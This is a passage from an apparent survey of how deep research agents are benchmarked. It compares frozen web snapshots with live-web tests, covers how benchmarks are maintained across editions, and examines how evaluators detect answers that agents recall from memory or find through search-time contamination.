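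One possible reason is that the newer models did less work. GPT-5.4 cost $0.14 to run, compared with $0.25 for GPT-5, and Opus 4.8 also cost less than Opus 4.6. FutureSearch gives agents short, simple prompts, and in 2025 Bosse and colleagues noticed that agents often stopped at the first plausible answer. But lower spending is not the full explanation, because Opus 4.6 at low effort cost less than Opus 4.8 at high effort and still beat it.

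The frozen pages may also be partly responsible. A newer model might look for sources that the crawl never saved, or it might have been tested later, when the live search returned fewer pages with saved copies. However, GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 0.540, close to the top, which counts against this explanation. FutureSearch could settle the question by running the same models on live and saved pages in the same week, as it did in 2025. Until it does, the leaderboard is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is worse than Opus 4.6 at research on the live web.

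### Fixed collections with their own search engine

Researchers can avoid relying on a live search ranking by saving a collection of documents and building a search engine for it. Huang and colleagues did this for DRBench Pro with a single copy of English Wikipedia. BrowseComp-Plus and DeepResearchGym use saved pages from many sites, for different purposes.

BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a version of BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find, that uses a fixed set of web pages. To find the supporting pages, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to search for evidence for every clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 produced no usable evidence and 137 for which they could not download every page. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest, marking the passages that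 supported each clue and looking for replacements where the evidence fell short. After this check, 830 questions remained.

The collection also needed distractors, documents that could mislead an agent. Chen and colleagues had a language model split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each, and saved the results. The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about 6 documents with supporting evidence and 76 distractors.

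With everything else fixed, Chen and colleagues could measure the effect of changing the retriever, the part of a search engine that picks documents for a query. Replacing BM25, a standard method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches by meaning, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. GPT-5 also needed slightly fewer searches per question, 21.7 instead of 23.2.

The retriever also changed the ranking of models. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 (15.5%), GPT-4.1 (14.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (14.3%). With the better retriever, Gemini scored 28.7%, behind the other three, which scored 35% to 37%. In a live test where each agent uses its maker's own search engine, researchers cannot separate the search engine's effect on the score from the model's.

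Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to find the documents with the better retriever, so finding the evidence was much harder for it than reasoning from it. Annotators confirmed that the documents also contained the answers to the questions it did not answer correctly.

Agents can score higher on a fixed collection than on the live web. With live Google search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, about ten points below its best result on the saved documents. This is unsurprising when all the evidence is among 100,000 documents instead of billions. The selection of questions probably helps too, because Chen and colleagues lost about a third of the original set, including questions whose evidence was on pages they could not download.

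Other researchers can reuse such a collection to test new ways of searching. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary command-line tools and no index, which would be impossible with the full set of pages that Google searches.

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service designed for the breadth of the web. It covers two existing collections, ClueWeb22-B, with about 87 million popular English pages gathered in 2022, and FineWeb, with more than 180 million pages from a December 2024 crawl. An agent can search for pages and fetch their text as the crawler saved it. Anyone checking the report's citations can fetch the same text, so changes to a site after the run cannot affect the result. EverydayBench had no such protection when the scores of its stored outputs fell 7.6 points in a month.

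Ning and colleagues tested five systems on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs, once with each system's usual commercial search and once with the 2022 collection. They took key points from pages that Bing's users had clicked and measured coverage as the share that appeared in each system's report. GPT-Researcher, the strongest of the five, rose from 60.6% with commercial search to 64.7% with the fixed collection. OpenDeepSearch rose from 32.9% to 42.8% and overtook Hugging Face's system, which had been slightly ahead. The ranking was otherwise unchanged. The gains do not prove that the fixed search engine is better, because the clicked pages came from the same 2022 collection.

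Citation support fell slightly, from 89.1% to 85.4% for GPT-Researcher. On individual questions, the citation scores from the two set-ups hardly agreed, because different search results lead an agent to make different claims. A fixed collection may therefore estimate a system's average score well but poorly predict how the system would handle any one request on the live web.

### What a saved copy leaves out

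If the crawl missed the ministry's notice about batteries, every agent fails that task, however well it searches. FutureSearch tries to solve this by saving tens of thousands of pages per task and giving all agents the same store. But a gap in the store does not affect all agents equally, because an agent that would never have found the notice loses nothing. In Wang and colleagues' test, agents using only the archive got about four fifths of the improvement they got from the archive and live search combined. Live search added most in technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decisive evidence in these fields is often on company and regulator sites. A news archive may lack such pages, and the battery report depends on them.

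Searching the live web with a date limit would avoid the gaps in a frozen copy, but it can let in later information, which is a bigger problem for a test that depends on what people knew at a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Pages at old addresses often contain updated text or links to newer stories.

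When a frozen copy lacks misleading pages, the gap is harder to notice because it makes the task easier. Bosse and colleagues point out that a designer can predict the route to the right answer and save the pages along it, but cannot predict every route to a wrong one. This could be a serious omission, since a single misleading document was enough to mislead agents in more than half of their reports in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The broad crawl and the BrowseComp-Plus distractors are attempts to restore misleading pages, but they probably restore only some of them, because both start from searches about the question itself, while a live agent also picks up false leads from pages it reads along the way.

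Many news sites block Common Crawl's crawler, which limits its use as a backup for research on current events. FutureSearch gets around this by downloading most of its pages through a paid service that can open hard-to-crawl sites. Saved pages always load, so agents avoid failures they would meet in practice, such as a site that is down or rejects automated visitors. This makes comparisons between models fairer, because whether a page is blocked on a given day has nothing to do with the model. However, it also means the test underestimates how often an agent will fail a customer.

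A capable agent may also look for the battery rule somewhere nobody foresaw, such as a customs database or the minutes of a standards committee, and find that the store has neither. RetroSearch also serves only fixed text, so an agent cannot fill in a search form or click through a site. Bosse and colleagues expect stronger agents to take more predictable routes to the answer, which would reduce the problem, but they concede this is not guaranteed. More predictable routes also seem doubtful for open-ended requests, where finding an unusual source is part of doing the work well. FutureSearch can add pages when it makes a new snapshot, which it must do anyway as models' training cutoffs pass the date of the old one.

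Commercial research products come with their own search, and outsiders cannot connect them to a saved copy of the web. Ning and colleagues could test the systems from Perplexity and OpenAI only with the companies' own search. Bosse and colleagues ran 11 products on the live web, once per task. They used only 66 of the 89 tasks because the other 23 required blocking certain pages. FutureSearch cautioned that these results would not be stable over time.

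The argument for a frozen test is that it gives every model the same tools, so it can compare the models themselves. But customers buy the whole product, including its tools. In FutureSearch's live tests, ChatGPT with o3 and web search did better than both FutureSearch's own agent running on o3 and OpenAI's dedicated deep research product. A test on saved pages could not have measured either difference.

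## How can a test use the live web and stay comparable over time?

Customers use research agents on the live web. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) surveyed professionals, academics and other users for *LiveResearchBench* and found that a large share of their requests needed real-time search. A frozen test cannot show whether an agent would notice last week's amendment to the battery rule.

Some evidence suggests that finding current information is a separate skill. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten search agents on 130 tasks, of which 57 clearly depended on the date, such as checking whether a hotel had rooms on a given night. Most agents scored lower on these 57 than on the rest. Human participants and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator scored about as well or better on them, so the tasks were probably not harder in general. Agents that could not browse live pages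 often gave outdated or invented details.

If the web changes between runs, some other part of the test has to stay the same for scores to be comparable. Designers have held constant the request, the method for checking answers, or the procedure for writing new questions.

### Keeping the request and letting the answer change

LiveResearchBench has 100 tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours of human work. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) require tasks to be user-centric, so that they reflect what real users want to know. Tasks must also be dynamic, so that an agent needs up-to-date information and cannot rely on its model's memory, and unambiguous, so that all agents and graders understand them in the same way.

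A task can stay current if its text includes a placeholder for the date, which the evaluator fills in on the day of the test. One task asks for a report on how artistic styles evolved from ancient civilizations "up to the present", followed by the placeholder. The bicycle maker's request could use the same placeholder: "List the battery safety rules in force on [date] in the following countries."

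Wang, Ming and colleagues removed ambiguity by prompting two research agents, from OpenAI and Google, to list the points in each draft question that needed clarifying. Experts then rewrote the question to settle those points. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each finished task, and several groups of experts reviewed the tasks and checklists.

The checklists specify what a report must cover but don't include the answers. For a question about the American market for enterprise AI services, one item checks whether the report gives the market's size in 2024 and 2025. The item stays valid if analysts revise their estimates, so there is no answer key to update. But a report with an outdated estimate could also pass, and the citation checks in DeepEval, the benchmark's grading suite, might not catch the error. The benchmark therefore requires agents to search the current web but only partly tests whether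 they report the current answer. Some tasks also depend on the date more than others. The history of art changes little from month to month, and the market question is about fixed years that are now in the past.

### Checking whatever answer the agent gives

Gou and colleagues checked the answers themselves more carefully. Their method relies on answers often being easier to verify than to find. In one Mind2Web 2 task, the agent must choose five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. Prices and stock change, so there is no fixed list of right answers, but the conditions a right answer must meet are known in advance.

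Each task has its own judging agent, a program that combines ordinary code with calls to a language model. It extracts the product names, prices and links from the answer. Then it opens each linked page and checks whether the text and a screenshot support the answer's claims. It also checks whether the answer meets the task's conditions.

The program arranges these checks in a tree. Every check at the bottom gets 0 or 1, and the scores above follow from the ones below. Some checks are critical, which means that failing one fails the whole branch:

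score of a branch = 0 if any critical check below it scores less than 1; otherwise, the average of the non-critical checks, or 1 if there are none

In the furniture task, the budget is critical and the five pieces are not. An agent that stays within the budget and gets four pieces right scores 0.8, but if it exceeds the budget, it scores 0. Every condition on an individual piece is critical, so a wardrobe of the wrong width scores 0 for that piece. The trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603.

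To test the judging agents, Gou and colleagues had a person repeat 720 of the bottom-level checks, on 15 tasks. The person and the agents disagreed on 35. A developer of the agents reviewed these cases with the person, and they attributed 27 to the person's mistakes, seven to the agents' mistakes and one to contradictory sources. Gou and colleagues therefore report an accuracy of 99%. That is probably slightly too high, because nobody reviewed the 685 checks on which the person and the agents agreed, and both may sometimes have made the same mistake.

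OpenAI's 2025 agent did best of the ten, fully completing 28% of the tasks. People completed 54% of a sample of 30, taking 18 minutes per task on average.

The method works only for certain kinds of request. Gou and colleagues left out questions whose answers change constantly, such as exchange rates, because the right answer could change between the search and the check. They also avoided requests to "list all" of something or find the cheapest, unless a fixed source could confirm the answer, because checking the items in an answer does not show whether any are missing. The judging agents also do not assess whether a cited page is trustworthy.

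### Writing new questions each year

Benchmarks with fixed questions also lose value as their questions and answers spread online and into training data. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating new questions automatically. The current edition has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, each with a short answer that depends on something that became known on or after January 1, 2026. Later editions can use a later date to stay ahead of models' training cutoffs.

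The process starts with about 50,000 people, organizations, products and events that had recently been in the news or on official sites. Three AI agents, all running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, then work in a loop:

1. The synthesis agent searches the web for facts about one of these subjects and combines them into a question. It may use older facts as clues, but the answer must rest on a new one. It also makes the clues vague, so that a single search is unlikely to solve the question.
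2. The filtering agent removes unsuitable facts. It checks new ones against other sources, because recent news contains more rumors, and drops older ones that are too well known.
3. The guidance agent turns the question into a reasoning graph, a diagram of the steps from the clues to the answer. It then tells the synthesis agent what to change in the next draft.

The graph uses three operations. Projection follows a relation, such as the one from the Turing Award to its winners. Intersection keeps what two groups share, such as winners who are women. Complement takes everything outside a group, such as people who have not won. Software searches the graph for redundant clues, which have no connection to the answer, and shortcuts, which are paths that skip some of the steps. The loop runs at least five times and ends only when the graph has five or more links and neither fault.

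EvoBrowseComp then has six models attempt each question three times. It discards a question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer, because the question probably has a second valid answer. It also discards questions that all six models can answer.

People then checked a sample of 400 questions against the evidence the agents had collected. The evidence was entirely correct for 94.2% of the questions, and 90.8% were unambiguous and matched their evidence. The answer always followed from the evidence. 87.8% of the questions passed all the checks, so about one in eight has some flaw. These flaws matter little when agents score below 50% but will matter more as scores approach 90%.

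Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, answering 46.2% of the English questions correctly with search tools. Without them it answered 9.0%, so most of its success came from searching. Six people who had two hours per question and no AI help solved 22%.

The scores also depend on a limit of 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% at high reasoning effort but 16.5% at maximum effort, because it exceeded the limit on three quarters of the questions. If next year's edition allowed 80 calls, the scores of such models could rise sharply even if the questions were no easier.

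The team plans to update the benchmark once a year. The process needs no human writers, but the first edition took about 40,000 hours of GPU time. The team gives this computing time and the scarcity of suitable new facts as reasons not to update more often.

### Building tasks from current pages and events

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) plan to update their benchmark, *LiveNewsBench*, every quarter, and one release cost them only about $700. They take events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and collect articles about each one from roughly 100 news outlets. GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires several of the articles, along with an answer. It then answers the question again from the same articles, and they keep the question only if the two answers agree.

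The test set has 340 questions about events from November and December 2025. A human reviewer approved 200 of them. The reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. Six models ranked in the same order on the approved questions as on the full set, which suggests that the flawed questions have little effect on the ranking. However, the approved questions make up most of the full set, so the two rankings were bound to be similar.

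The choice of search tools had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the benchmark's own tools and 90% with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the benchmark's tools and 40% with Anthropic's. Changing the tools between two editions could easily shift scores by more than any real difference between the models.

LiveDRBench gets new tasks through what Java and colleagues call problem inversion. They start with a question about a document whose answer is already known, such as "What properties did this paper measure for this material?" They then reverse it, so that the agent gets the properties and has to find the material and the paper. If more than one material fits, they add properties until only one does, or add the other valid answers to the answer key. They made questions about flights the same way, using official accident reports. In one, the agent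 must identify an airliner that landed safely after an unusually high number of failed attempts.

Every new paper or accident report can supply another question, and Java and colleagues present this as an easy way to update the benchmark as the web changes. But a person still has to check that each new question has only one answer, and many papers describe similar materials.

The answers in LiveNewsBench, and most in LiveDRBench, do not change after the question is written. Zhang and colleagues rejected questions whose answers might shift as events unfolded, and are working on a separate extension for such questions. These benchmarks usefully test whether an agent can find recent or obscure information, but an agent could do well on them and still report a repealed battery rule as current.

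*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from live pages and adjusts their difficulty during the test. An AI examiner picks a topic from Google Trends, finds a page with many links and follows some of them to build an information tree, in which each page leads to more specific ones. Moving down the tree adds reasoning steps (depth), and moving across it adds information to collect (width). One question might describe a handheld console from 1989 without naming it and ask the agent to compare its battery with its competitors'. The examiner writes the marking criteria from the same pages.

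Two agents answer each question, and the examiner compares their answers. If both do well, the next question goes deeper and wider. If both do badly, the examiner moves back up the tree. If one wins narrowly, the next question targets the loser's weakness. The match ends after a clear win, a large enough lead or a maximum number of rounds.

In DR-Arena, Gao and colleagues ran six agents from 2025 in a tournament and compared the ranking with that of Search Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed systems. The rankings differed only in the order of the fifth and sixth agents, so the rank correlation was 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94. Such a close match is unlikely to arise by chance, but it is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests because the agents ranked second to sixth in Search Arena were nearly tied. Only 17 rating points separated second place from sixth,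 so people would prefer the second-placed agent to the sixth in about 52% of direct comparisons. Two experts audited 64 rounds and found the marking criteria factually correct in 89.1% of them.

All pairs of agents started from the same 30 trees, which makes the matches fairer. But later questions depend on how the two agents perform, so different pairs answer different questions. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that changes to web content can prevent exact reproduction. They accept this because freezing the search environment would make it easier for test material to leak into training data.

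### Comparing one edition with the next

A new edition can be harder or easier than the last even if its designers follow the same procedure. The news may have been simpler that quarter, or a newer model may write more difficult questions. Filters can also change the difficulty. EvoBrowseComp drops questions that all six of its test models can answer, so if the team uses stronger models next year, they will drop more of the easy questions and the remaining set will be harder.

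Matching the structure of the questions doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. EvoBrowseComp's English questions average 8.62 nodes in their reasoning graphs, close to the 8.85 in BrowseComp, an older set with fixed questions. Yet GLM-5 scored 39.2% on the new questions and 62.0% on the old ones, and the gap was even larger for two other models. Leaked answers may explain part of the gap. Different test conditions may also contribute, since the BrowseComp scores came from the models' developers.

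The choice of questions also introduces random error. For an agent that scores about 46% on 400 questions, the standard error from this source is about 2.5 points, so the same agent's scores on two equally hard editions could differ by as much as 7 points. Running the agent several times on each question does not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from which questions are in the set.

Makers of school and university entrance exams have long solved a similar problem with anchor questions, which appear in more than one edition. A live benchmark can do the same, and it can also run an older agent on the new edition. Suppose an evaluator does both and gets these results:

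| | Old tasks, last year | Old tasks, now | New tasks, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 46% | 42% | 36% |
| New agent | not yet released | 55% | 50% |

On the same tasks in the same week, the new agent leads the old one by 13 or 14 points. The published scores, 46% last year and 50% now, differ by only 4 points. But the old agent now scores 4 points lower on the old tasks than it did last year, which points to changes in the web, and another 6 points lower on the new tasks, which suggests that they are harder. If the new agent led by 13 points on the old tasks and only 3 on the new ones, the evaluator should suspect that the old answers had leaked.

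Anchor tasks need protection because their answers can spread each time the tasks are reused. Mind2Web 2 offers a partial model by publishing the text of its 120 test tasks but keeping its judging programs private. Evaluators also have to check that the anchors' answers are still correct, or changes on the web will look like changes in the agent.

Old agents are hard to preserve too. Companies withdraw models and change their search services without notice, so an open-weight model with a simple, fixed set of tools is the safest choice. Even then, the old model's training data contains nothing about recent events, while a newer model's may cover some of them. If the old model scores lower on new tasks, part of the drop may therefore come from having less relevant training data. Using several old agents of different ages would make this effect easier to see.

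EvoBrowseComp's plan for yearly updates covers removing old questions and adding new ones, but not linking scores from one year to the next. DR-Arena's ratings also need linking, because a rating measures an agent's strength only relative to its opponents. If all six agents were replaced, a rating of 1,050 next year would not measure progress since this year.

### Repair, retirement and versions

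Some tasks will break between editions. Evaluators need to set rules for handling them before seeing how the agents perform, to avoid inconsistent repairs like those made to WebVoyager.

Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTrail*, describe one of the more complete procedures. Their benchmark has 2,524 requests that an agent must carry out on live websites with the help of a user's browsing history. Before each round of tests, they take these steps:

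1. Replay. Software repeats recorded visits to the site, without a language model. If at least three of them still reach the right page, the task stays.
2. Recheck. If the replay fails, a language model gets the full request, including the target, and tries to complete it by another route.
3. Repair. If the model fails too, the task may still make sense with a new target. If a shop no longer sells a certain book, for example, another in the same genre can replace it.
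4. Retire. If no repair is possible, the task leaves the benchmark.

Yang and colleagues then publish a dated version with a list of the excluded tasks. Anyone comparing results from two versions can recalculate both scores on the tasks that appear in both versions.

The replay takes little compute because most tasks never need a model, but it only shows that a task is still possible. A site redesign might double the number of clicks, or a new target might be much easier to find than the old one. Gou and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with others of similar complexity, but the replacements may also differ in difficulty. Running an old agent on both the original and the repaired tasks would give some evidence of whether the difficulty has changed, though only while the original still works. Retiring broken tasks can also gradually distort a benchmark. If tasks on frequently changing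 sites keep breaking, the ones that remain will come mostly from stable sites, and the benchmark will largely stop testing agents on the changing sites that justified using the live web.

Tasks can also expire because models have learned the answers. The EvoBrowseComp team plans to give each question to the strongest available models without tools and remove it if most of them answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues retire questions by age. Questions about events from the latest two months form the test set, those from the month before form a validation set for tuning agents, and older ones become training data.

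No rule for maintaining a test can make a score from March directly comparable with one from September. Evaluators should run all the agents being compared within the same few days, using the same date in the prompts and running them from the same country. They should also alternate between agents, so that a change partway through does not affect only one of them. Repeating one agent's run at the end of the period would show whether conditions had changed.

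The judge should check each answer soon after the agent finishes, since delay alone lowered scores in EverydayBench. A hotel price may need checking within the hour, while a battery regulation will usually stay the same for weeks. The evaluator should also save every cited page at the time of the run and record the exact versions of the model and its tools. Other researchers can then repeat the grading even if the pages have changed.

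## How can a test tell research from memory or a leaked answer?

An agent can give a right answer without doing the research, even when all agents face the same tasks in the same week. It can recall the answer from its training data, or remember a likely answer and search only to confirm it. It can also find the test question and its answer online, which researchers call search-time contamination.

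Suppose a benchmark asks when the amended battery rule took effect. One model learned the date in training and answers at once. A second half remembers the date, searches for it and finds the official notice. A third finds the answer in a copy of the benchmark. All three answer correctly, but none has shown that it could find a rule it had never heard of. Confirming a guess is often an efficient way to work, and customers have little reason to object to it. But it matters in a test, because the same agent may do much worse on a rule newer than its training data.

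### Recalled answers and confirmed guesses

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, first examined how much agents rely on memory in BrowseComp, an older set of questions whose answers are hard to find. The researchers gave each model four attempts per question without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. This way of counting makes memory look more reliable than it is, since a model could reach 44.5% with only 11% of its attempts correct.

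Search raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points to 73.0% and DeepSeek's by 49.4 points to 69.8%. MiniMax scored higher, but DeepSeek seems to be better at searching. Assuming search never made a model miss a question it could answer from memory, MiniMax found 51% of the answers it didn't know and DeepSeek found 62%.

*LiveBrowseComp* then had agents search the BrowseComp-Plus collection with every document that supported the right answer removed. Six models averaged 26.1% without tools and only 6.2% with this search. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that agents search mainly to confirm guesses, and abandon correct ones when they find no confirmation. That is plausible, but the prompt without tools also told models to make their best guess, while the search prompt asked for rigorous cross-checking. Some of the remaining documents also looked relevant but were misleading. In a research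 report, an agent is often right to drop a claim it cannot support.

The search logs are more direct evidence. In more than half of all queries, the key information came from the model's own reasoning rather than a page it had retrieved. This alone doesn't count against the models, because good researchers also come up with their own leads. But when a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

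### Questions newer than the training data

To make memory less useful, the researchers had people write 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact from the previous 90 days, taken from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out prominent events, which models may learn about quickly. Reviewers rejected a question if older pages could replace all the recent evidence, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

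Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop from BrowseComp averaged 28.6 points and ranged from 13.8 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. The paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 40 points, which does not match these results. A separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not harder for someone who has to search for everything.

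The agents' inability to answer from memory is therefore a good explanation for much of the drop, but probably not all of it. The agents used a single search provider, which may cover obscure new pages poorly. BrowseComp's answers have also leaked into public data, as Wang and colleagues note in the EvoBrowseComp paper, and this may have raised the older scores.

*LiveBrowseComp* also concludes, on weaker evidence, that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new test was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, but with 11 models such a gap could easily be chance. The same three models took the top three places on BrowseComp and the new test. Lower rankings changed a lot, with DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last place to sixth.

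### Answers found during the search

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, showed that agents can find test answers without anyone intending it. They tested three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. The official copy had restricted access, but other users had posted open copies.

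A link to a dataset does not prove that the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore separate three levels of leak. (They are not the team behind EvoBrowseComp.)

- Benchmark metadata: the search results include an address that suggests test material, such as one containing the dataset's name. Software compares every address with a list of patterns.
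- Question context: the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer. Software finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by that of the question.
- Explicit answer: the page contains both the question and the correct answer. An AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this decision. Its instructions exclude pages with a merely similar question, such as one about a patient of a different age.

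The metadata check also flags pages that contain no leaked answers, because its patterns include all of GitHub and common words such as "test" and "question".

The check for explicit answers is much more precise. When people reviewed the 39 steps it had flagged on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, about 95% were real leaks. They did not look for leaks it had missed. On the first 160 questions of another set, Medbullets, people labelled the leaks themselves, and the check had 100% precision and 83.3% recall. That recall is based on at most 12 leaks, since the check flagged only ten steps in all of Medbullets.

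Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, using six sets of medical and scientific questions. The table's last column, calculated from their results, leaves out the questions for which the agent found the answer.

| Question set | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when found | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
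| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 97% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 98% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 95% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 74% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 | 100% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 89% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

Leaks were most common in MedMCQA, a 2022 set of Indian entrance exam questions that many exam-preparation sites repost. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy exceeds 95% once the agent has found a leaked answer, however hard the task, but their own results for MedXpertQA and Medbullets are lower. An agent can still go wrong partly because websites often list the answer options in a different order, which confuses it for a step or two.

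They also report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on HLE-149, the biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall accuracy, 24.83%, and its accuracy on questions with no metadata flag, 20.78%. But the agent found the explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which added at most 2 points if it would have failed all three without the leak. The rest of the gap comes from questions with weaker flags, which may have been easier.

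An agent can also find a leaked answer that it didn't need. Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked pages are very unlikely to have added more than two percentage points.

Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources, opened no such pages on MedQA but often opened them on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a medical database that Valyu searches. The paper gives both 65% and 78% as the rate. Contamination is hard to distinguish from research in this case, because a research agent should find the study that answers a medical question.

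### Are leaked questions as hard as clean ones?

Wang and colleagues compare accuracy on contaminated and clean questions, which assumes that the two groups are equally hard. Their own results make this doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 90% of unflagged questions correctly, but only 62% of those where it found the question's context without the answer. Seeing the question again is unlikely to have lowered accuracy that much. A better explanation is that hard questions lead to longer searches, which turn up more test material. If so, the comparison underestimates how much leaked answers help. It would overestimate the effect on a test set where the easier questions have spread more widely online.

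Running the same questions with and without the leak avoids the problem. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the questions for which agents had retrieved a copy from the site. Accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reruns showed that the leaks had helped Perplexity's deep research agent, although comparing contaminated with clean questions had shown no benefit.

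Blocking a site can also change the rest of the search. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, controlled for this by giving models each question in three versions: with no planted document, with one containing the right answer, and with a matching one containing a wrong answer. Accuracy was 19 to 26 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one. That gap includes both the help from a right answer and the harm from a wrong one. The three models tested were also small and old. The experiment also showed that leaks can hide real differences between models. The larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5.0 points when no document was planted, but the lead disappeared when both could find the right answer.

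### From short answers to reports

We can't infer much about reports from the leak rates for medical exam questions. Exam questions circulate on many websites, and an agent can get full marks on one by copying a single letter. Nobody has posted a finished report that answers the bicycle maker's request. But many report benchmarks start from a published article and measure how much of it an agent's report covers. If the agent finds that article, it can copy the main findings, the structure and the list of sources.

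Deep research agents often draw on the reference answer itself. In *SurveyLens* (2026), systems write survey articles on topics that already have a human-written survey. Of 197 articles by deep research agents, 93 (47%) relied substantially on that survey, compared with 2 of 200 by plain language models. The check could not detect paraphrasing without a citation, so the true share may be higher. The effect on scores is less clear. On one measure of agreement with the human survey, the agents stayed slightly ahead of the plain language models even without the affected articles.

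*TaxoBench* (2026) asks agents to find and organize the papers on a topic, and compares the results with expert surveys. In 504 runs, seven agents retrieved the survey behind the task 119 times, but one agent, Qwen, made 77 of those retrievals. Such leaks can therefore affect comparisons between agents as well as overall scores.

### Why a snapshot ages

A frozen copy of the web prevents an agent from finding pages published after the snapshot date. But if the training cutoff of the agent's model is later than that date, its training data may include information about later events.

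FutureSearch's forecasting benchmarks show how quickly a test's answers can end up in training data. Agents forecast events that have since been decided, using only web pages saved before the outcome. The plan for the first edition, *Bench to the Future* (2025), was always to add new questions as training cutoffs advanced. Its questions date from early 2025, before the cutoffs of most leading models. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues introduced the second edition in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, with questions asked in October 2025 and decided by December. They found that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, had already learned some outcomes in training and so could not be tested.

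The third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions dated late April or May 2026. Claude Opus 5, the best single model on it, has a training cutoff of May 2026. FutureSearch ran four checks on the model before publishing its result:

1. Recall probes. It asked the model to choose the winners of five events from May 2026, such as the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. The model got none right. Its knowledge seemed to fade around March, before the questions begin.
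2. Timing gradients. If the model had learned outcomes in training, its lead should be largest on questions decided close to its cutoff. Instead, the lead was smaller on questions decided within days of late May than on those decided six weeks later.
3. Confidence audit. A model that knows outcomes should often be almost certain. Claude Opus 5 made fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of its rivals. It was never almost certain and right when every other model disagreed.
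4. Trace audit. In the model's largest wins, every important source it cited was older than the question's date and available to all the models. A sample of its searches contained no terms that only later events would have suggested.

The probes are the weakest of these checks because there were only five. A model that knew half of such outcomes would miss all five only about 3% of the time, but a model that knew one in five would miss them all about a third of the time. The timing check is more convincing because it uses the whole set of questions.

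Another check would be whether the lead is concentrated on hard questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted known outcomes in one of two otherwise identical models. That model's scores rose as they planted more outcomes, and rose most on hard questions.

FutureSearch found no sign of leaked outcomes but could not rule out a subtler advantage. A model trained on news from spring 2026 can search more precisely even if its training data doesn't include the outcomes. The leaderboard models' training cutoffs range from June 2025 to May 2026, so this advantage may affect other comparisons too.

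Evaluators also need to check a model's own account of its cutoff. For three models without a published date, FutureSearch asked about events month by month and noted when the correct answers stopped. Two had named dates that were months off, and the third had named none.

Newer knowledge can lower a model's score on a test of current facts if the answer key comes from an older snapshot. For example, a model that remembers the amended battery rule will contradict the older key. Live questions also become less reliable for telling research from memory as they age. The recent facts in LiveBrowseComp date from early 2026, so newer models may already know some of them.

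### Comparing the remedies

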